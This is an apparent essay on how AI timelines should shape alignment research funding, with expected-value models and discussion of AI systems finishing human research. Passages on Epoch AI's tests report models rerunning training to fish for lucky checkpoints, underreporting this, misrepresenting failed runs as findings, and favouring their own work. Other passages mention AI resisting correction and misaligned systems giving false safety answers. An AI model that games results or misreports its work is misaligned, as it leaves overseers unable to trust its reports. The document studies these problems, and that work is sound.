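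Grants have a different problem, because ambitious proposals seldom have good short-term milestones and applicants often lack experience that a funder can easily assess. Braun thinks this problem probably exists in any field, does not blame grantmakers for it, and thinks Coefficient Giving is trying to overcome it.

If good proposals go unfunded because they are hard to judge, a funder who wants to correct this will know that some neglected agendas are good but will struggle to tell which. Braun says funders could make more use of leading interpretability researchers, who get far fewer requests to assess proposals than they could handle, and expects the same is true in other areas.

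In a comment, Buck Shlegeris asked which ambitious directions Braun was glad people had pursued "ex ante", meaning based on what they could have known at the start. That is a sensible standard for a funder, because results depend partly on luck. In Shlegeris's view, the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) meets it but mechanistic interpretability does not. Shlegeris thinks the air of ambition around interpretability made the research worse, on top of the opportunity cost, and wishes people had turned pragmatic sooner or been more careful in claiming progress towards ambitious goals.

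Yet ARC has a similar goal. *Returning to ARC*, by ARC's returning executive director, describes "an ambitious bet" on finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and using them to detect and address misalignment. Ambition alone therefore can't explain why Shlegeris approves of ARC's work and regrets the other agenda. ARC's methods are more theoretical, and it has been a small group, so it kept few people from other work. If each additional researcher contributes less, someone can consistently be glad that ten people are working on a problem and sorry that 300 are. Shlegeris did not give this explanation, but it fits the complaint about opportunity cost.

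Braun replied that they probably disagree about how much more valuable ambitious work is than incremental work. Neither offered a way to measure the difference, so a funder has to look at the particular agenda and why people left it.

Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead, because there seems to be no path to understanding deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking. A funder should lower D in response, since this is a judgment about the agenda's merit from someone who once hoped it would succeed. Lindsey's reasons, by contrast, concern monitoring and investigations, which make pragmatic work more valuable to a company with models in use without making full understanding any less valuable. A philanthropic funder with no models to monitor could sensibly pay for some of the work such a company sets aside, and Gao's defence of the ambitious goal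 shows that informed researchers still want to pursue it.

When nobody qualified has examined an agenda, the funder can pay a sceptical expert to spend a few months looking for a fatal flaw before it commits eight years of funding.

A funder should distrust its own accounts of its impact, whether or not it gives neglected agendas extra weight. *What just happened?* points out that the future could go so many ways that people can easily rationalise almost any research as useful on the margin. The post is most critical of researchers inside AI companies, who have strong incentives to do this. A funder fond of an obscure theory can make the same mistake by focusing on the one scenario in which everyone else's work fails.

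### If no quick approach would work

One argument for long-term research applies however crowded the area is. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that researchers should choose long projects even if they are convinced that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe soon and that nothing anyone could do in time would lower the risk. Long projects will probably never be finished in that case, but quick projects are useless by assumption, so even a small chance of having more time favours the long ones. For the same reason, a pessimist can still see value in recruiting researchers and building up the field.

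Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of coming early, and a long project is worth 10 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. The long project's expected value is 2, compared with zero for the quick one. If the chance of early arrival rises to 99 per cent, the long project's expected value falls to 0.1, which is still higher than the quick one's.

Suppose the quick project has some chance c of working after all, and that success would be worth 30 if AI comes early, ignoring any value it has if AI comes late. At an 80 per cent chance of early arrival, the quick project is worth 0.8 × c × 30, which exceeds the long-term project's value of 2 once c is above about 8 per cent. At a 95 per cent chance, the quick project is worth more once c is above 2 per cent. Timelines therefore matter unless c is exactly zero, because with any higher c, a sufficiently short timeline favours quick work.

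The post's author does not hold the pessimistic view and recommends funding a variety of projects, since some approaches might be ready soon. A commenter went further and argued that nobody could justify being confident that no quick approach exists, because the field had hardly tried any.

Recent experience does not show that c is near zero either. Reading a model's written reasoning is a quick method that may be becoming less effective. Lindsey notes that OpenAI, too, found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. But Anthropic is responding by developing another fairly quick method, inspecting the model's internal activity. The premise must also rule out quick work outside alignment research. If Jurkovic's campaign for a slowdown has a 5 per cent chance of working, it is a better bet than the long project in the example when the chance of early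 arrival is 95 per cent, but not when it is 80 per cent.

The premise is more plausible for an individual than for the field as a whole. The same commenter encouraged people to follow their aptitude, because they are very unlikely to do important research otherwise. A mathematician who would be poor at running experiments may have a c close to zero. If the theory team's members are like that, ending their grant would free up the money, but the funder would still have to find other people to form five good testing teams.

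### Wentworth's 18 months

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that timelines hardly matter when choosing research, even for someone who thinks quick approaches can work. Wentworth estimates that implementing the best available alignment idea, running basic tests and deploying it would probably take under six months, but allows about 18 months because projects overrun. If takeoff is further away than that, he argues, researchers should spend their time looking for better ideas and a deeper understanding, which may include experiments. He puts the threshold for recruiting and training people at about five years. Beyond that, whether takeoff is 10, 30 or 100 years away may matter greatly for survival but changes few decisions.

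A commenter called sudo objected that some research, such as work on defining agency (what makes something an agent with goals), is unlikely to produce useful results without a long investment. Wentworth disagreed and called this a crux. In Wentworth's view, foundational progress that matters mostly comes from solving problems that block many different approaches, so each solution should open up new strategies along the way. Wentworth doubts that work without such intermediate benefits is on the right path.

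This disagreement affects the theory programme's break-even ratio. The earlier calculation assumed that the programme produces nothing usable until it is complete. Suppose instead that each of its eight years, starting in January 2027, yields an eighth of the total value, and that developers can use each part two years after the team finishes it. On the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes, with arrival equally likely throughout each presidential term, the chance that a part is ready to use in time falls from 63 per cent for the first to 24 per cent for the last. The programme then keeps about 40 per cent of its value instead of 24 per cent, and the break-even ratio drops from 3 to 1.8, so timelines still matter, but much less.

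A funder could therefore ask the theory team what a developer could do with its results after two years, and after four. Under short timelines, a team whose early results would be useful has a stronger claim to funding than a team whose theorems are useless until the last one is proved.

Daniel Paleka also objected that timelines are closely correlated with whether the first dangerous systems will resemble today's. Interpretability methods built for transformers, the design behind current language models, might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but thought researchers should study it directly instead of estimating dates. Adam Jermyn replied that dates provide separate information. For example, if humanity lost the ability to make computer chips, AGI would take longer, leaving time for somebody to invent a more efficient design. The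 longer a funder expects timelines to be, the stronger the case for funding theories that cover many kinds of learning system over work on transformers.

The commenter jacob_cannell compared AGI with the aeroplane. Scientists had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers began experimenting, and by then it was too late to influence that science. By analogy, if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the exploratory theory behind it already exists, and someone who needs five years of training to contribute will be too late. The analogy fits building AI better than aligning it. Engineers can build a system by trial and error without knowing why it generalises as it does, so the theory that alignment researchers want may still be missing when AGI arrives.

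Some recent forecasts weaken Wentworth's claim more than these objections do. Wentworth accepted that timelines matter if there is a substantial chance of takeoff within about 18 months, but said in 2022 that most forecasters were very confident there was not. By August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 23 per cent chance that AI would match top experts by the end of 2027, and Jurkovic's latest median forecast for superintelligence is early 2028. By Wentworth's own rule, these forecasts make timelines relevant to the choice of research, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast does not.

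Sudo also suggested that people with short timelines should pay engineers to shorten the 18 months. That would help both slow and quick research, since every theory has to go through the same step before anyone can use it.

### Bets that fail for different reasons

An agenda that is no better than mainstream work, or even somewhat worse, can still deserve funding if it would succeed where mainstream work fails. OpenAI helps fund the Alignment Project for this reason, as it accepts that today's methods may stop scaling. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company has an advantage in research that needs its own models and a lot of computing power, but that progress towards AGI may depend on breakthroughs that "change the shape of the alignment problem". The project covers subjects as far from ordinary machine learning as cryptography and game theory.

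Suppose mainstream projects can work only if future AI resembles today's, and that there is a 50 per cent chance it will. If it does, each project has an independent 60 per cent chance of success. Each project's overall chance of success is therefore 30 per cent. Two projects have only a 42 per cent chance of at least one success, because both fail if future AI is different.

The alternative is to pair one mainstream project with a theory whose success doesn't depend on the resemblance. If the theory has a chance x of succeeding in time, the chance that at least one of the two succeeds is 0.3 + 0.7x. This matches the 42 per cent for two mainstream projects when x is about 17 per cent, so the theory can be little more than half as likely to succeed as a second mainstream project and still add as much.

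The required chance falls quickly as the field funds more mainstream projects. The combined chance of success of these projects can't exceed 50 per cent, however many there are. In the last column of the table, the theory has a 24 per cent chance of being in time, based on the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes. The mainstream figures already allow for timing.

| Mainstream projects already funded | Gain from one more (percentage points) | In-time success the theory needs to match it | Success the theory needs if given enough time |
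|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 17% | 71% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 8.3% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.6% | 2.5% |

If the field has funded only one mainstream project, the short timeline makes the theory a poor choice, because it would need a 71 per cent chance of working and few theories have that. The required chance falls to one in forty if the field has funded five. So the timeline's influence on the next grant should depend on what the field has already funded. The true effect is smaller than in the example, because real mainstream projects rest on several different assumptions and would not all reach the same ceiling.

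Paleka's objection to Wentworth further strengthens the case for the theory. If AI that comes late is also more likely to differ from today's, the theory tends to be ready in the cases where mainstream work has failed. In the extreme case, where the two never succeed together, their chances of success add up, and the theory needs only a 12 per cent chance to help as much as a second mainstream project would.

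A slow or abstract theory can still rest on the same assumptions as mainstream work. If the theory programme's theorems apply only to today's neural networks, they depend on the same assumption as the testing projects. Funding a theory with a 17 per cent chance of success alongside one mainstream project would then raise the chance that at least one succeeds by about 7 percentage points, instead of the 12 it would add if the two were independent. A funder looking for uncorrelated work should compare what a theory assumes about future AI with the assumptions behind its other grants.

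The calculation also assumes that one success is enough, but developers may need both a theory for training a system and a reliable way of monitoring it. In that case, independence is a drawback because it makes it less likely that both projects succeed. If each project has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 18 per cent if they share the mainstream assumption, but only 9 per cent if they are independent.

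## Whether AI systems can finish what people start

Premise 3 is that the theory programme is worth little if transformative AI arrives before it is finished. On the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes, the programme's break-even ratio is 3 if an unfinished theory is useless, but only 1.16 if it keeps half its value. How much value an unfinished theory would keep depends mostly on what AI systems could do with the team's notes.

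### Why AI researchers might need human agendas

Vladimir_Nesov accepts that people would need decades to make some research directions practical, but argues that AI systems that can do research may appear around the time of takeoff and will need something to work on. People can direct these systems to an existing agenda if they understand it well enough to describe it. Otherwise they have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what is worth studying. Progress now makes it easier to describe an agenda and to tell whether it deserves the AI's time. Nesov therefore thinks people should make as much partial progress as they can in the years or months before takeoff, even on agendas they have no hope of finishing.

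The argument matters most for subjects such as agent foundations and decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. It matters less for interpretability, because that work could be useful sooner. The argument also does not depend on AI arriving late. A funder who was certain that transformative AI would come in January 2030 could still start the theory programme in 2027 for the three years of work it would produce by then.

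In the expected-value formula, this is a claim that r, the residual value, is well above zero. To estimate r, a funder has to ask how much the team's unfinished work would add to what an AI system could do without it. An AI system that could develop a theory of generalisation from nothing in a week would be very useful, but that usefulness would not count towards r. Knight Lee, a commenter on the post, wondered whether some ideas would take so much superintelligence to complete that the human start would hardly matter.

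A simple formula includes this comparison:

r = A × (D₁ × C₁ − D₀ × C₀)

A is the chance that AI systems become able to do the research while there is still time to use the results. D is the chance that somebody directs them to the problem. C is the chance that they then finish what the team would have finished, in a form people can rely on. The subscript 1 means the AI systems have the team's unfinished work, and 0 means they do not.

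With invented values of 0.6 for A, 0.5 for both D₁ and C₁, 0.2 for D₀ and 0.3 for C₀, r is 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.06), or about 0.11. If D₀ and C₀ stay the same, half a theory is worth more than half as much as a whole one (r above 0.5) only if almost everything about the handoff goes well, with values like 0.9 for A and 0.8 for both D₁ and C₁.

People disagree about whether AI systems can finish alignment work that people start, because AI can speed up capabilities research as well as alignment research. A commenter called Haiku thought alignment research almost certainly could not outpace capabilities research even if the two started level, and pointed out that alignment research is far behind. Davidmanheim was more hopeful, since superintelligence might take a long time even if an early form of AGI comes soon. If takeoff lasts only about a year, as Kokotajlo's inputs imply, the theory team's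 notes would be useful only if AI systems became good at theory early in that year and developers could still change how they trained the next system.

### Who would direct the AI researchers

In the highest-rated reply to Vladimir_Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that researchers who expect AI to finish their work should have different priorities from those who expect to finish it themselves. AI agents will pursue an agenda only if a company's leaders choose it, or if the leaders let the agents decide and the agents choose it. If the leaders do not respect an agenda, the work on it will probably have been for nothing. Jurkovic therefore wanted researchers to focus on being credible and having a widely accepted account of how their work would help. Jurkovic did see some hope that the agents would recognize the merit of an unpopular agenda and argue for it.

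Jurkovic also expected a period when AI agents are very good at carrying out research but poor at managing it. Companies would then want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and would be less likely to hire people without recognised credentials or good relations with them. Projects that need a lot of engineering should wait until AI has made engineering cheap. For example, the theory team could work on its definitions first and build software for large experiments later. But Jurkovic noted that delaying engineering can make it harder to impress companies, because working software may impress them more than a definition does.

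John Wentworth replied that company leaders would not matter much, because no company had a big lead, the best models did not stay private for long, and developing models takes different skills from using them. If even one leading company kept selling access, outsiders could use nearly the best AI on any agenda they liked. He advised researchers to learn to use AI well for research instead of trying to win over executives.

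Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies' advantage is computing power, and that once AI can automate research, they will keep more of that power for their own projects than they sell. Outsiders could still work faster than before, but Teixeira thought that would not help if dangerous AI arrived faster still. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all. Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might stop selling their best models, perhaps because criminals could use them for cyberattacks, or might sell them only to large, vetted customers. Ruthenis added that if progress accelerates, a 90-day lag could become as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released four years apart.

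By 2026 there was more evidence for Ruthenis's view. Resolution's founders write that some of the most capable models will now stay out of general use for significant periods. They expect that companies may refuse to share these models with outside groups that lack strong security, and that companies may not be the only ones deciding who gets access. Resolution wants to be large partly so that many research projects can share the cost of security and a lot of computing.

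But some outsiders do get access to non-public models. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) had access to one from Anthropic when it settled a famous conjecture in quantum computing, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). A small theory team without such access has a lower D₁ than a team with it. A funder could raise D₁ for all its grantees by negotiating access for them as a group. Ruthenis had proposed a similar arrangement, in which a company on good terms with a developer such as Anthropic would get early access and share it with a range of trusted alignment researchers.

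### Bad directions and untrustworthy researchers

Charbel-Raphaël's tenfold discount was for timelines of months or a few years. If the theory programme has a 5 per cent chance of being in time, that discount implies that r is about 0.05, roughly half the value in the example above. Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing, but questioned how much better, and whether the same hours would do more good in work on current systems or in governance.

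Charbel-Raphaël also warned that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas. In the formula, this would make C₁ lower than C₀. If the team's work raises D from 0.2 to 0.5 but lowers C from 0.3 to 0.1, r falls slightly below zero, because more AI systems work on the problem but mostly in the wrong way. Charbel-Raphaël suggested that people might do better to give AI researchers less guidance but of higher quality, perhaps about research methods or verification.

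The same comment raised the possibility of motivated reasoning. Theorists who fear that short timelines have made their work pointless would want to believe an argument that it is still useful. The argument may still be right, but a funder should get its estimate of r from someone who does not depend on the grant.

Other commenters replying to Vladimir_Nesov questioned whether anyone could trust the AI. Kajus thought the idea depended on confidence that the AI researcher really was trying to help. Haiku was sure that it would not be, and said that AI was becoming more resistant to correction as it became more powerful. Kabir Kumar objected to the assumption that AI could be capable enough for alignment research without acting much on its own goals. Another commenter saw no mistake in this assumption, because the AI systems of the time were like that.

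The amount by which distrust lowers C depends on how people check the work. A company that asks a misaligned system whether its successor is safe has little protection against a false answer. If it asks the same system for a proof of a precise mathematical statement, a much simpler program can check every step, so the system's motives hardly matter.

### Proofs that AI systems completed in 2026

One of the year's proofs closely fits what Vladimir_Nesov described. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies appreciably, at least one variable should have an appreciable influence on it. They could not prove this, but they showed that if it was true, quantum computers could not be exponentially faster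 than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most inputs, with speed measured by how often each machine has to look at the input. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he cared about the conjecture for this reason.

PSI announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on 6 November 2026, along with a complete version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already received the proof and worked through it with help from Anthropic's public models. The next day they published *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which explains the argument to other specialists in four main steps and connects each to earlier research. The proof also established a result about quantum computers that had been missing this piece for 17 years.

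The initial human work clearly mattered. Without the 2009 paper, nobody would have had much reason to direct an AI system to that particular statement about polynomials, and nobody would have learned anything about quantum computers from a proof of it. Checking the proof by computer also mattered, because an earlier attempted proof, which Aaronson blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

The Riemann Hypothesis, a much older problem, had a similar history. Bernhard Riemann put it aside in 1859 "after some fleeting vain attempts" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a generalised version in 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take 201 days to read at one line a second without a break. People can accept a proof of that size because a computer has checked it,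 and they only need to confirm that the theorem at the top is the one they wanted.

Experts can also give AI systems a good question while being wrong about the answer. The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues say for decades, with extreme confidence, that it was 2. On 24 November OpenAI's AI proved that it is 9/4. Charbel-Raphaël's worry about entrenching bad ideas therefore applies less to precise questions, since experts' wrong guesses don't stop an AI system from proving the right answer.

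An unfinished approach to a question may be worth much less than the question itself. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximately best solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces texts in which Moshkovitz described OpenAI's construction as "alien craziness" and still thought there might be a proof by a more natural route. OpenAI's paper refers to a lot of earlier work, so the AI may have learned from human attempts, but it did not need to finish the proof Moshkovitz had in mind.

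The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean certificate, though some of the other 371 results do not, and at the time hardly anyone understood any of them. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. This lack of understanding would be a problem for a theory of generalisation, because a developer who knows only that a theorem is true may not see how to use it to change a training method, or notice that its assumptions do not hold for their system.

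These results favour alignment agendas that end in statements a computer can check. Like Aaronson and Ambainis, the theory team could write a precise statement about training, prove that the statement, if true, would let a developer predict behaviour in untested situations, and leave the statement itself unproved if proving it is too hard. If AI arrived early, the unproved statement would be the easiest part to hand over to it.

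### Research that ends in a judgment

Much alignment research does not end in a theorem, and AI systems have done worse at such research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a machine learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked for a new training method that beat a strong existing one.

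Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 per cent of the paper's gains on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent at similar running times, because it slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied its method from earlier ones. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol did not report its reruns.

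The results from newer models come close to a direct test of a handoff, because their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method based on a partial reconstruction of the published technique. Fable 5.1 began to implement the technique but gave up after several negative experiments, as a scientist on a short grant might. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result, so carrying out the idea was difficult, as well as having it. A half-finished theory helps an AI system less than a finished paper does. On this evidence, C₁ for open-ended experimental work was still low in the autumn of 2026.

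Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

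A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a particular concern for handoffs, because a system might replace the theory team's definitions with worse ones.

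The tests probably understate what people and AI could do together. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain that each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. A theory team handing over its work would answer questions and correct mistakes. The scores are also rising quickly, from 65 per cent of Epoch AI's requirements for the best models in October to 82 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November. A handoff in 2029 would involve much better systems than these.

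Better systems may not solve the problem, though, if people cannot tell good work from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI systems that are honestly trying to help. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically wrong, and an AI system trained on that judgment learns the same errors.

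Deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe to deploy is a task of this last kind, because nobody can put the system in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the real danger. In most sciences, later results expose errors in this kind of judgment, but an overly optimistic AI developer could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

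Bowkis and colleagues expect people to miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Training an AI system on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI system doing research might put a test for deception in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would show the model that it is being tested. Their arguments may also become too strange for people to follow.

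Mistakes in AI research may also be more alike, because copies of the same model do much of the work. Suppose a new system starts with even odds of being safe, and ten papers each double those odds. If the papers are independent, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them worthless as evidence, the chance of danger is about 5 per cent, some fifty times higher, even though every paper's conclusions followed correctly from its assumptions.

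Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to make AI systems reliable at these tasks. One is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgment into parts that people can check. The other is to train the systems on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, which would be safe only if somebody could predict how trained systems generalise. The theory programme aims to make that prediction possible, so developers may need some of the theory before they can safely ask AI systems to finish the rest. This is a reason to start work on the theory early and to doubt that AI systems could make up for a late start.

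### Theory as a filter

Resolution's founders share these concerns but think that theory makes automation more feasible. AI systems can produce far more ideas and experiments than people can examine, so the bottleneck is rejecting the bad ones. The founders say "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds. A team that works on both theory and experiments can check whether each idea makes mathematical sense and whether its predictions hold up.

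A hypothetical example shows why a second filter helps so much. An AI system produces 1,000 ideas, 10 of them good. An experimental test passes 90 per cent of the good ideas and 10 per cent of the bad ones.

| Stage | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Experiment | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Experiment, then an independent theoretical check | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |

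The gain depends on the two filters making different mistakes. If the theoretical check passed every bad idea that had already passed the experiment, the share of good ideas would stay at about 8 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem of shared errors, which would be more likely if the AI model that ran the experiments also wrote the theory than if people wrote it.

The founders acknowledge that the filter has limits. Resolution's theories will describe simplified systems, so even a formal proof will leave doubts that an experiment could reduce. Somebody also has to decide which theorems are worth proving, and the founders suggest the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. People learn this kind of judgment through long experience and close mentoring, and AI systems do not yet have as much of it as the best human researchers. The founders plan to collect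 examples of expert judgment for models to learn from. They are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are not plotting against them.

Resolution also describes a way for unfinished research to be useful without being handed to AI systems. Timaeus's theory of learning might show when in training a developer can best influence a model's behaviour, but not what behaviour to aim for. Scalable oversight might supply the aim but fail because of habits the model has already learned. Neither would be enough alone, but partial solutions to both might be enough together. An isolated theory team would be less likely to discover that its work fits with another team's, so part of the value of its unfinished work depends on how often it talks to other teams. The founders note that if superintelligence is a few years away, groups that exchange ideas only every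 six months would have very few chances to do so before it arrives.

### Which unfinished work keeps its value

The formula for r gives very different values for different kinds of unfinished work. The next table keeps A at 0.6 and uses invented values for the other inputs, chosen to fit the evidence above. The last column compares the theory programme with the testing projects under the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes, assuming that late testing results are worth nothing.

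| What the team leaves behind | D₁ × C₁ | D₀ × C₀ | r | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new, precise problem and a proof that solving it would help | 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| Clear definitions and a record of failed ideas | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| Half a proof of a problem that is already famous | 0.6 × 0.75 | 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| A flawed framework that people believe | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.2 × 0.3 | −0.01 | 3.1 |

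Premise 3 is roughly right for the last two rows and too pessimistic for the first. Even in the first row, unfinished work keeps only about a fifth of its value, well short of the half that would make timelines nearly irrelevant. A funder who expects several years in which capable AI researchers work under human control would use a higher A and get higher values throughout.

Residual value matters more on shorter timelines. On the illustrative version of Kokotajlo's newer view, raising r from zero to 0.22 lowers the theory programme's break-even ratio from 5 to 1.7. The true reduction would be smaller, because the team would have only one year of notes if AI arrived in 2028. But it would still be large enough that a funder with very short timelines would care more about what the team writes down in its first year than about whether it ever finishes.

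A commenter called Mis-Understandings inferred from Vladimir_Nesov's argument that, if AI help is coming soon, the most important things to produce are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it can work at all. This favours agendas in which people can do the hard part first. For the theory team, the hard part is probably finding a definition of generalisation that matches what developers care about. Routine theorems about toy systems can wait, since AI systems already prove them well.

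Records of failed ideas take little effort to keep and could save AI researchers a lot of time, but only if they explain why each idea failed. An AI system that reads only that an approach did not work might never try it, even if the obstacle was a calculation that took people a year and would take the AI an hour.

People who can judge the work may be the most valuable thing an unfinished programme leaves. Moshkovitz could get useful answers from GPT-6 Astra about the Unique Games proof because she knew which claims to ask for. Blanc and colleagues could explain PSI's proof a day after its announcement because they already knew the related mathematics. Four years on the theory programme would train several people who could supervise AI systems working on generalisation and notice when a definition no longer served its purpose. They would be useful even if the theory were wrong, but they would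 need access to the AI systems, as Jurkovic warned.

Large pieces of software and measurements of particular models keep the least value, because AI systems can probably redo the software more cheaply and the models will be out of date. If the testing projects are late, they therefore leave little behind except trained staff and reusable methods. Mis-Understandings also named work that people cannot easily hand over to AI, such as developing ways to hide information from AI systems and working on questions whose answers are hard to judge. Davidmanheim thought AI could still help with these, though people would have to check the results to a higher standard.

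A funder could soon replace invented values of C₁ with measured ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose using the notes, code and meeting records of finished research projects to test how well AI agents continue a project from the middle, compared with people. Giving some agents only the original question would show how much the earlier human work contributed. One of the testing projects could run this experiment within 18 months, and the theory team could keep its own records in a form that allows the same test each year.

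## Whether a funder can tolerate failure and still stop projects

A funder who starts the theory programme will eventually have to consider ending it. The funder can be strict about the project and still tolerate failure by being patient with the people working on it.

### Keeping the people when the project ends

In Manso's model, researchers are protected after an early failure, but the method that failed is not. A funder can likewise end work on an agenda and keep paying the team while its members find something better to do.

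This also gives the funder better information. The theory team will usually be the first to know that its definitions do not work, but its members have little reason to say so if they would lose their jobs. *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) analyses an organisation that runs a project of uncertain scope and takes advice from a better-informed expert who wants to stay employed. The best long-term contract sets a deadline and offers incentive payments that fall as the deadline approaches, so the expert loses money by dragging the project out. A research funder can also reduce the conflict directly by promising that the job will outlast the project.

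For the theory programme, the funder might promise the team two years' salary if the agenda ends, even if the team proposes ending it. In return, the team would publish an account of why the idea failed. The promise need not be permanent, because after two or three projects the funder will have a better idea whether a researcher whose projects keep failing is unlucky or bad at choosing them. Whether the researcher tested ideas properly and gave up promptly on the bad ones is better evidence than any single failure.

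### Bad evidence and too little time

A funder can stop a project because the idea looks wrong or because too little time remains to finish it. At a review, the funder should continue if

P × V × K > C

P is the chance that the idea works, and V is the value of a success that comes in time. K, which is q + r(1 − q) in the earlier formula, is the share of that value the funder can expect to keep given the timeline. C is the cost of finishing and excludes money already spent. Evidence against the idea lowers P, and a shorter timeline lowers K.

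Suppose P is 10 per cent, V is 1,000, K is 0.24 and C is 20. The left side is 24, so the funder should continue. If an experiment then halves P, or new forecasts halve K, the left side falls to 12 and the funder should stop. The funder's next step should depend on whether P or K fell.

If a project stops because the evidence is bad, the team should publish the reason and move on, and a later pause in AI development would not be a reason to restart. If it stops because time is short, the idea may still be right, so the team should write up its work for AI systems to continue, look for a smaller result it can finish, and record what it would need to start again. The funder also needs different advisers for the two judgments. Mathematicians and machine learning researchers can estimate P, but most have no special knowledge of when transformative AI will arrive.

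A funder can tell the two grounds apart by asking whether it would resume the project if it learned it had ten more years. Sometimes the answer is mixed, because slow progress is evidence for both grounds. If the theory team takes four years to find a definition it expected to find in two, the idea looks less promising and the finished theory will come later.

The passage of time alone does not weaken the case for a project that stays on schedule. On the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes, the theory programme starts with a 24 per cent chance of being in time. If transformative AI has not arrived by January 2029, that chance rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.72, or 33 per cent, and the funder has less of the work left to pay for. Timing gives the funder a reason to stop only if forecasts have shortened enough to outweigh both changes, or if the team has fallen behind.

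### What a review is worth

Suppose an agenda has a 5 per cent chance of success, and success would be worth 1,000. The first stage costs 2 and the second costs 20. A funder who pays for both stages expects a value of 50 and spends 22, for a net gain of 28.

Now suppose that reviewers check the first-stage results, and that they wrongly stop 30 per cent of good agendas and wrongly pass 20 per cent of bad ones. Good agendas that pass make up 3.5 per cent of the total (0.05 × 0.7), and bad ones that pass make up 19 per cent (0.95 × 0.2). The funder therefore pays for the second stage 22.5 per cent of the time, and its expected cost is 2 + 0.225 × 20, or 6.5. The expected value is 35, so the net gain is 28.5.

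The next table adds a less accurate review and shows what happens if success is valuable only when it comes in time.

| Plan | Expected cost | Net gain if certain to be in time | 50% chance | 24% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund both stages | 22 | 28 | 3 | −10 |
| Review stops 30% of good agendas, passes 20% of bad | 6.5 | 28.5 | 11 | 1.9 |
| Review stops 50% of good agendas, passes 20% of bad | 6.3 | 18.7 | 6.2 | −0.3 |

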